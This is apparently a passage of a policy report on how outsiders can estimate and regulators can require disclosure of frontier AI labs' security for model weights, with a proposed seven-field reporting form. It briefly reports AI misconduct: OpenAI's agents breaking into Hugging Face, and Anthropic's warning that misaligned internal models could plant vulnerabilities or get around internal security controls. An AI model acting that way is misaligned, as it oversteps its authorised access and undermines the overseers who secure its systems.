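To estimate the spending gap, a reader needs to know the annual cost of SL5 and how much Firm C now spends on security. None of the three regimes requires Firm C to report its security budget, and published estimates of SL5's cost are scarce and rough.

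Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, estimates that building full-scale SL5 facilities in the United States would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it does the national laboratories. The essay doesn't break the figure down or explain how he reached it.

Nevo's figure also does not separate the cost of security from the cost of the data centres, and ordinary data centres already cost this much. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* puts the cost of owning and running a data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment at $8.5 billion a year. Over three years, that is $25.5 billion, before any protection against a foreign state's hackers. Much of Nevo's figure could therefore be for buildings and chips that a lab would need anyway.

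The draft standard for SL5 by Thiergart and colleagues gives a better idea of where the extra money would go. Facilities have to follow parts of the US government's construction standard for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Racks of chips that process the weights need shielding to keep radio signals from leaking out, and links between sites need two encryption devices from different suppliers. The standard also has five tiers of staff vetting, from basic checks to interviews with an employee's references and close monitoring at work.

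Firm C could fall short of SL5 even with unlimited money, because some of what it would need isn't for sale. Thiergart and colleagues say that a company may need government help to vet its staff well enough, and that chips with the right security features take years to develop. The security professionals Dean polled mostly agreed that a company would probably need government assistance to reach SL5.

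Security measures can also restrict or slow a lab's work, which doesn't show up in its security budget. The draft requires large data transfers between the most protected areas to be made on encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that security against states would slow research a lot, including safety research. If Firm C spent $5 billion a year on research and the new rules made its staff 10 percent less productive, it would lose about $500 million of work a year, even if its security spending stayed the same.

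The price also depends on what the data centre is for. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for running finished models and says companies could build it today with proven technology. These centres would have limited outside connections, fixed software and few people allowed in, so RAND recommends them for national security work, emergencies and pilot projects. Firm C couldn't easily use one to train its next model or serve millions of customers, so the cost of one would be a poor guide to the cost of securing the whole company.

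*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the policy research organisation IAPS, argues that including security features when a data centre is first built is simpler and more cost-effective than adding them later, and sometimes the only way to have them. It adds that companies are building data centres at an unprecedented rate and that these are not on track to withstand advanced attacks by states. Two firms with the same number of chips could therefore face very different bills for SL5, depending on whether their data centres were already built.

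### Firm C's spending gap

Suppose Firm C's computing equipment is equivalent to Epoch AI's one-gigawatt data centre, so it costs $8.5 billion a year. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much SL5 would add to that. The table shows increases of 5, 20 and 50 percent, and is based on Firm C now spending between $50 million and $400 million a year on security. All five numbers are guesses.

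| Cost of SL5, as a share of $8.5 billion | Yearly cost of SL5 | Gap if Firm C spends $400 million | Gap if Firm C spends $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $425 million | $25 million | $375 million |
| 20% | $1.7 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.65 billion |
| 50% | $4.25 billion | $3.85 billion | $4.2 billion |

The gap is between $25 million and $4.2 billion a year. The top of that range is 168 times the bottom, which makes it useless for deciding whether Firm C spends enough.

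A law requiring Firm C to publish its budget would do little to narrow the estimate at first, because the cost of reaching SL5 is the bigger unknown and disclosing its current spending would not reveal it. If Firm C announced that it spends exactly $200 million, the gap would still be anywhere from $225 million to $4.05 billion, a range only about 8 percent narrower than before. If someone instead established that SL5 costs 20 percent extra, the gap would be between $1.3 billion and $1.65 billion, even with the budget still secret.

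### What securities law adds

Companies whose shares trade in the United States must also make disclosures to investors, two of which concern cybersecurity. Item 106 of Regulation S-K, a set of disclosure rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires a company to describe in its annual report how it assesses and manages material cybersecurity risks. The description must cover whether the company uses outside assessors, how the board oversees these risks and which managers are responsible. Item 106 doesn't require the company to report what it spends on security, which attackers it could stop or anything specific to model weights.

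If Firm C went public, it might disclose in its Item 106 statement that its security chief has twenty years' experience and reports to the board every quarter. That would be equally true of a company at SL2 and one at SL4, so the estimate wouldn't change.

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K is more promising. It requires a listed company to report a cybersecurity incident publicly within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, which roughly means important to a reasonable investor. The incident need not have hurt anyone. If a spy stole Firm C's only valuable model, the firm would have no duty to tell California or New York, but it might well have to tell its shareholders in a public filing.

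Such a theft could stay secret in several ways. Firm C might never notice it, or might decide that it wasn't material, because a foreign intelligence service that keeps its copy to itself doesn't take away any customers. The US attorney general can also delay a report if publishing it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and the theft of a frontier model by a rival state is an obvious candidate for such a delay.

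Still, the lack of a report from a listed company is slightly stronger evidence that no theft occurred than the lack of a report under the state laws. In the earlier example, the yearly chance of theft was 10 percent. If a listed company noticed half of all thefts and reported half of those, a year without a report would lower the estimate to about 7.7 percent, compared with 9.95 percent under the state laws alone.

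### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, is a rare example of what a company that mostly develops AI discloses under securities law. Form S-1 doesn't require the Item 106 description, so Anthropic wouldn't have to provide it until it files an annual report.

About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover threats to the business, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes its model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. Nolan quotes a less familiar warning, that misaligned models used inside the company could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems". Controls like Firm C's, which are mostly meant to keep people out, might do little about a weakness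 that the company's own model wrote into its code.

These warnings don't show how well Anthropic protects its weights. A company about to sell shares has a strong reason to mention every danger, because investors can sue if it leaves out an important one. Even a lab at SL4 would call its weights a target. Frameworks have the opposite bias, because the company has reason to make its protections sound good in them.

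Statements about the past are more informative than warnings about what could happen. CTB with Zhou Zhou report that Anthropic admits its measures for complying with export controls have not always been effective, and that outsiders have got around its controls. This admission is specific and embarrassing, but it concerns who can use the models. Someone can get around a ban on customers in China without copying the weights.

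*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten main takeaways from the filing. They include about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power and $131 billion on hand, but no figure for security spending. The rules don't require Anthropic to report one. A company can record security engineers' salaries under research, guards under the cost of running data centres, and background checks under administration, so an investor would have no way to add them up.

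The figures do help show whether a leading lab could afford SL5. A cost of $30 billion, at the lower end of "tens of billions", would be 23 percent of Anthropic's cash or just under 4 percent of its computing commitments. This would strain its finances, since it has already promised much of its money to suppliers, but it isn't obviously unaffordable. How much Anthropic spends on security now is unknown.

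Insurance premiums might be another way to price part of the gap, since insurers charge more to cover badly protected companies. But premiums would reflect only the losses that insurers were willing to cover, and Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that "no single insurer", and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### Why group accounts don't help

Google, Microsoft and Meta have published accounts for years, but these cover the whole group. Alphabet, Google's parent, has reported the general costs of Google DeepMind within a catch-all category for group-level activities. Microsoft has divided its results between office software, cloud services and personal computing, and Meta between its apps and its virtual reality business. An outsider can't work out the AI lab's total costs from such divisions, let alone its spending on security.

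Even a fully open group would struggle to report how much it spends on securing its AI lab, because the same people and systems protect several businesses. Suppose a group spends $4 billion a year on security, and its AI lab has 2 percent of the staff and 30 percent of the computing power. Accountants could legitimately put the lab's share at $80 million by dividing the cost by staff, or at $1.2 billion by dividing it by computing power. A company with one main business, like Firm C, could at least report its total without having to divide it.

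Larger companies can also leave out thefts more easily. A stolen model might be worth most of what Firm C owns, so Firm C could hardly call the theft immaterial. A group with hundreds of billions of dollars in sales could more easily call the theft of the same model immaterial, although it would harm everyone else just as much.

### How to state an estimate

An estimate should name the attacker and the asset, because "Firm C is two levels short" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the result. Firm C might have no gap against a standard state operation, but it must have one against a top-priority operation. RAND describes research know-how as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and Dean compares stealing 2 terabytes of weights with stealing 1 kilobyte of research secrets, so Firm C's range for weights is probably too optimistic for its know-how.

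Dean's estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic describe December 2024, two years ago, so repeating them as current would misrepresent them.

The evidence should include who wrote each document and whether anyone checked it. Thiergart and colleagues thank senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic for contributing to the SL5 draft, but this isn't evidence that either company is building to SL5. They add that being listed doesn't even imply endorsement.

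The estimate should give both ends of the range and the reason for each. Averaging 1 and 3 to get a gap of "2 levels" hides the most important information, that the public documents can't distinguish a company one level short from one three levels short. Decimals are worse, since the levels are only ranks. A reader with no sound basis for estimating a spending gap should leave it blank.

For Firm C, a member of the public could write:

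*On 6 December 2026, Firm C's protection for its model weights was one to three levels below SL5, the level RAND's 2024 report sets against a top-priority state operation. The estimate rests on Firm C's October 2026 framework, which no outsider has publicly verified. The gap is at least one level because Firm C disclaims such attacks, and could be three because it doesn't claim to stop insiders. If Firm C has overstated its security by one level, the gap is two to four levels. Its spending gap is unknown.*

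## How a reporting duty could be written to measure security

The estimate for Firm C was so wide because the firm's documents left out a few facts it already had on file. A law or regulation could require companies to report those facts. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". For a reporting duty to measure security, every company would have to report results in the same format and on a schedule.

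### Seven fields

The table is a draft of such a form. Companies would file it every six months and keep the records behind their answers for five years. The record-keeping matters because state laws don't specify what evidence a company must keep, even after an incident (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*).

| Field | What the company reports | Public sees | Regulator sees | Auditor sees |
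|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker defended against | The strongest of RAND's five classes its security is built to stop, and whether that includes employees the attacker has bribed; separate answers for weights and know-how | The answers | The answers | The argument behind them |
| Progress toward the required level | The level reached on each route, and the controls still missing, with planned dates | Target level and date | Level of the weakest route, without naming the route | The full list |
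| Date and scope of the last independent test | Dates, number of testers, routes they could attack and access they started with, for every outside test in the past year | Dates and routes | Everything | Everything |
| Result of that test | Whether the testers could have copied the weights, in the testers' own judgement | Yes or no, after 90 days | Yes or no, at once | The testers' report |
| Unresolved serious findings | Number found in the past year, number fixed, age of the oldest still open | Nothing | The numbers | Descriptions |
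| Security staff | Full-time staff who protect weights and internal systems, with contractors separate; number of people who can read the raw weights | A band for the second number | Both numbers | Payroll and access records |
| Spending | One of five yearly bands, from under $50 million to over $1 billion | Nothing | The band | The accounts |

### What the answers would reveal, and how to game them

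Firm C left open in its framework whether it could stop standard state operations, and the first field would require it to choose. A company could exaggerate by choosing OC4, the class for such operations, because it hopes to stop them, so the auditor should see a written argument for the answer. A company without one would struggle to show that its answer was reasonable. Other companies would choose too low a class to avoid liability, but they would then have to explain to their customers why they plan only for amateurs.

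None of the laws sets a required security level, so whoever writes the form has to pick one. SL4 would be a sensible target for now and SL5 for later. Companies should report their weakest route rather than the percentage of controls they have in place. In the first example, Firm A and Firm B each had 120 of 200 controls, so both would report 60 percent, though a criminal gang could get into only one of them. A company could also raise its percentage by doing the cheapest controls first. Companies could still set very distant deadlines, but a regulator comparing five companies' forms would notice if one had chosen a much later date than the others.

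Independent tests are the most valuable part of the form and probably the easiest to game. A company could hire weak testers, keep them away from its buildings and staff, or warn its employees the week before. It could also commission several tests and report only the best result. If testers would break into an SL2 company 80 percent of the time, a company that ran five independent tests would have a 67 percent chance of at least one failed break-in to report (1 − 0.8^5). So the form has to cover every test, and the company should register each one with the regulator before it starts, as drug companies do with clinical trials. The auditor should approve each test's scope.

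A count of unresolved findings can make the more careful company look worse. A company that finds 40 serious flaws and fixes 36 has four left, while one that barely looks might find three and fix none. A regulator can tell them apart if each also reports how many serious flaws it found and the age of the oldest unresolved one. The testers should decide what counts as serious, because otherwise the company could relabel a serious flaw as moderate.

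The number of security staff roughly indicates whether a company could carry out its security plans. Six people, for example, probably could not build defences against a foreign intelligence service. But a company can inflate the figure by counting its IT help desk or the people who test whether its models refuse dangerous requests, so the definition of security staff has to exclude them. The number of people who can read a model's raw weights is more useful, and an auditor can check it against the access records.

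Spending is the weakest field, and should be the first to go if the form had to lose one. Learning Firm C's exact budget would have narrowed its spending gap by only about 8 percent, and a band would narrow it less. The field is mainly useful for helping a regulator notice when a company has cut its security budget while its computing costs grew. A company could hide such a cut by including other costs in the total, such as ordinary building guards.

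The two most useful answers for a member of the public would be the attacker and the test result. In the Firm C example, a reader who knew only the test result had a 72 percent chance of guessing the firm's level correctly. Knowing the attacker as well would raise that to 82 percent, if both facts are reliable.

### Objections

Publishing a list of a company's missing controls would help attackers, so only the auditor would see that list, on the company's premises. The public would get coarse answers, and the 90-day delay would give the company time to fix the weaknesses the testers used. Security researchers often give software makers about that long to fix a flaw before publishing it.

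This doesn't fully answer the objection. If four labs report that testers failed to get in and a fifth reports that they succeeded, a spy learns which lab to try first. A capable intelligence service could probably find this out anyway, but a criminal gang might not be able to. Publishing the results still seems worth that risk, because without them the fifth lab's customers and investors have no reason to press it to improve. A regulator that disagreed could publish how many of the five labs the testers got into without naming them, but then outsiders couldn't compare the labs.

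A related objection is that the regulator's files become a target. One break-in at a state office could expose every large lab, and a small office will not be able to defend its computers against a foreign intelligence service. The best protection is for the office to hold little worth stealing. Under this draft, a spy who stole the regulator's whole file on Firm C might learn that it had three serious flaws, the oldest five months old, but not what they were. Sharing also creates more copies to steal, so states should not send each other the detailed security answers, even over the secure platform that Narayan suggests.

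Companies will also optimise whatever number they report. This is sometimes the aim, since a company that fixes old flaws because the regulator can see their age has improved its security. But a company can improve some numbers without improving security, by relabelling staff and spending or choosing an easier test. The form therefore leaves outsiders to judge tests and flaws, and auditors should vary the methods of attack from year to year. Even so, a company might neglect to protect research know-how because the tests are about weights, and no short form can entirely prevent this.

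Spending is a poor proxy for security, so some would object to including it at all. Nobody should rank companies by it, and keeping the figures from the public prevents most of the harm from reporting them.

Finally, compliance takes people away from security work. If two people spend two weeks on each form, two forms a year would take eight person-weeks, or about a sixth of one full-time job. That is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The tests would take much more time, since engineers must host the testers and then fix the problems they find, but this is itself security work. The burden would become unreasonable if California, New York and Illinois each wrote a different form, so the states should accept a common one.

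### New York could start first

New York has the most direct route, because section 1429 lets its new office consider additional reporting requirements. That wording is tentative, but the New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act strengthens the case for using the power. Its findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures", and a common form would standardise the disclosures for the first time.

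The office could also add the fields to the ownership statement under section 1428. Companies have to renew that statement when the reported facts change, so a failed test might trigger an update. But the items listed in section 1428 all concern who the company is and who owns it, and a court might decide that the office can ask only for similar facts.

Under either route, the RAISE Act's exemptions from public records requests don't mention a filing like this one, so only more general exceptions, such as the one for trade secrets, could keep answers meant only for the regulator confidential. The office should resolve this before collecting anything sensitive. The safest fix would be an amendment that exempts the filing.

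Money is less of an obstacle, since large frontier developers each pay a share of the office's operating costs. The office could hire security specialists and charge the developers for them. Its deputy director, Marc Gilman, previously ran compliance at an AI security company, according to Spangler. That experience should help with writing a reporting form, though perhaps not with judging a penetration test. The office could also use its yearly reports to ask the legislature for any power it lacks.

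StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a broader bill, introduced in late October, that would require state-licensed examiners to evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. The bill would cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, including well-funded start-ups with no revenue. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which supports the bill, told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as company researchers so that companies can't run "circles around them".

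The examiners could do the auditor's part of the draft form if their remit included security. But the bill's quarterly reports cover how much of a company's AI research is automated. This is relevant to security because a model that can do research is a more valuable target for theft, but it doesn't measure how well the company protects its models. The legislature would still have to add fields that measure protection.

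### California and OpenAI's request

The report that California's Department of Technology must produce by 1 January 2027 offers little help in measuring security, because it only has to address the definitions in SB 53. It could help bring more companies under the law, but they could still describe their security in the same vague terms.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 itself. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that it was the first major lab to call for changes to the law. The request came in a LinkedIn post by OpenAI's global affairs team, a month after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and had two main parts:

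- SB 53 should cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and developers should monitor those models for potential serious incidents.
- Developers should strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models can't get around internal security controls.

This would add duties but hardly measure security. OpenAI defined the incidents as conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. That describes a model attacking another company. It would not cover a spy copying OpenAI's weights, because the spy is not a model and OpenAI is not a third party to its own servers.

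The cybersecurity part of OpenAI's request is more relevant here, since some controls that contain a model also make its weights harder to steal. But a company could comply by adding controls without disclosing how well they work. The legislature could make the duty measure security by requiring outside testers to try to defeat those controls and report the result, which is the fourth field of the draft form.

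The request is still politically useful. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank study covering events up to June 2026, reports that legislators removed provisions for third-party evaluation from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before the final versions. An amendment is easier to pass when one of the largest companies has asked for a stricter law. Governor Newsom may be receptive too, since Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes him as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

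Ziosi co-wrote a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, on how to make SB 53 work. The report describes SB 53 as an approach in which companies disclose evidence and government bodies verify it. According to the report, early choices, including how detailed frameworks are and how incident information is sorted, will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It calls for fuller information about serious incidents and for California to strengthen the system of people and organisations that assess AI companies.

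That description is generous, because SB 53 gives officials no routine way to check what a company writes about its servers. OES also can't demand more detailed frameworks. The state could publish guidance on what a good security section contains, with the seven fields as one possible standard for how much detail is enough, but companies could ignore it. Before incident reports could measure security, California would have to make companies report thefts that hurt nobody.

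If the legislature added the fields, it wouldn't need to create a new filing system, because companies could send the confidential answers to Cal OES with their summaries of internal-use risk.

### Two ways for the EU to add the fields

The AI Office already receives more information about security than any American state does, so it needs comparable answers more than longer ones. Article 56 of the AI Act, which governs codes of practice, provides for companies to report their results against key performance indicators "as appropriate". It also requires the AI Office to encourage the review and adaptation of codes. An updated Code could therefore include the form, with a fixed list of attackers replacing the Security Goal's free text.

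Updating the Code would take negotiation, and a company that disliked the result could refuse to sign it. It would be faster for the AI Office to send every developer of a model with systemic risk the same seven questions as a formal request for information. The Office asked some of these developers about security in August 2026, so this would mostly standardise what it already does. Companies that haven't signed the Code would also have to answer.

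The public would learn nothing from such a request, because the answers are confidential. To inform the public, the Code's drafters would have to change Measure 10.2 so that the published summary included the class of attacker and the result of the last test. This would be a small addition to a document that companies already write.

### What Washington could override

The American routes depend on whether the federal government lets states regulate AI developers. President Trump's order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. A White House official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so New York could still adopt a security form, though it might have to defend it in court.

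Congress could do much more. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light-touch national law that would override existing and future state AI laws. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). For three years, it would stop states from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

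The draft seems to apply to laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If Congress passed it in early 2027, states couldn't require a security form until early 2030, after the date by which the SL5 Task Force hopes to make SL5 possible. There would be no state reporting during the years when labs most need to improve their security.

In return, the draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. If those audits included attempts to steal the weights, they could measure security better than anything the states now require. If they covered only the models' behaviour, the country would lose its existing disclosures about security without getting a replacement.

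| Federal step | Effect on state reporting | Security measurement it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Possible lawsuits and loss of funds; state laws stay in force | None |
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | Would override state AI laws if Congress enacted them | None specified |
| Executive order, June 2026 | None | None; companies may let the government examine models before release |
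| House draft, June 2026 | Would freeze laws on AI development for three years | Possibly, through audits twice a year |

A single federal form would spare companies from filling in three, and the federal government has agencies that know how foreign intelligence services operate and can keep classified files. But a federal law could easily leave out security. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals for frontier AI and found security measures in all of them except Anthropic's suggested template for legislators, an omission it called surprising. If Congress borrowed from that template, its law could require less about model weights than the 17 words in California's law do.

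House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours, Tech Times reported, and a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Congress still hadn't passed a comprehensive AI law by late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. New York therefore has good reason to adopt the form soon. Even if Congress later overrode it, federal drafters could copy a working model and use at least one round of answers to see which fields companies had learned to game.
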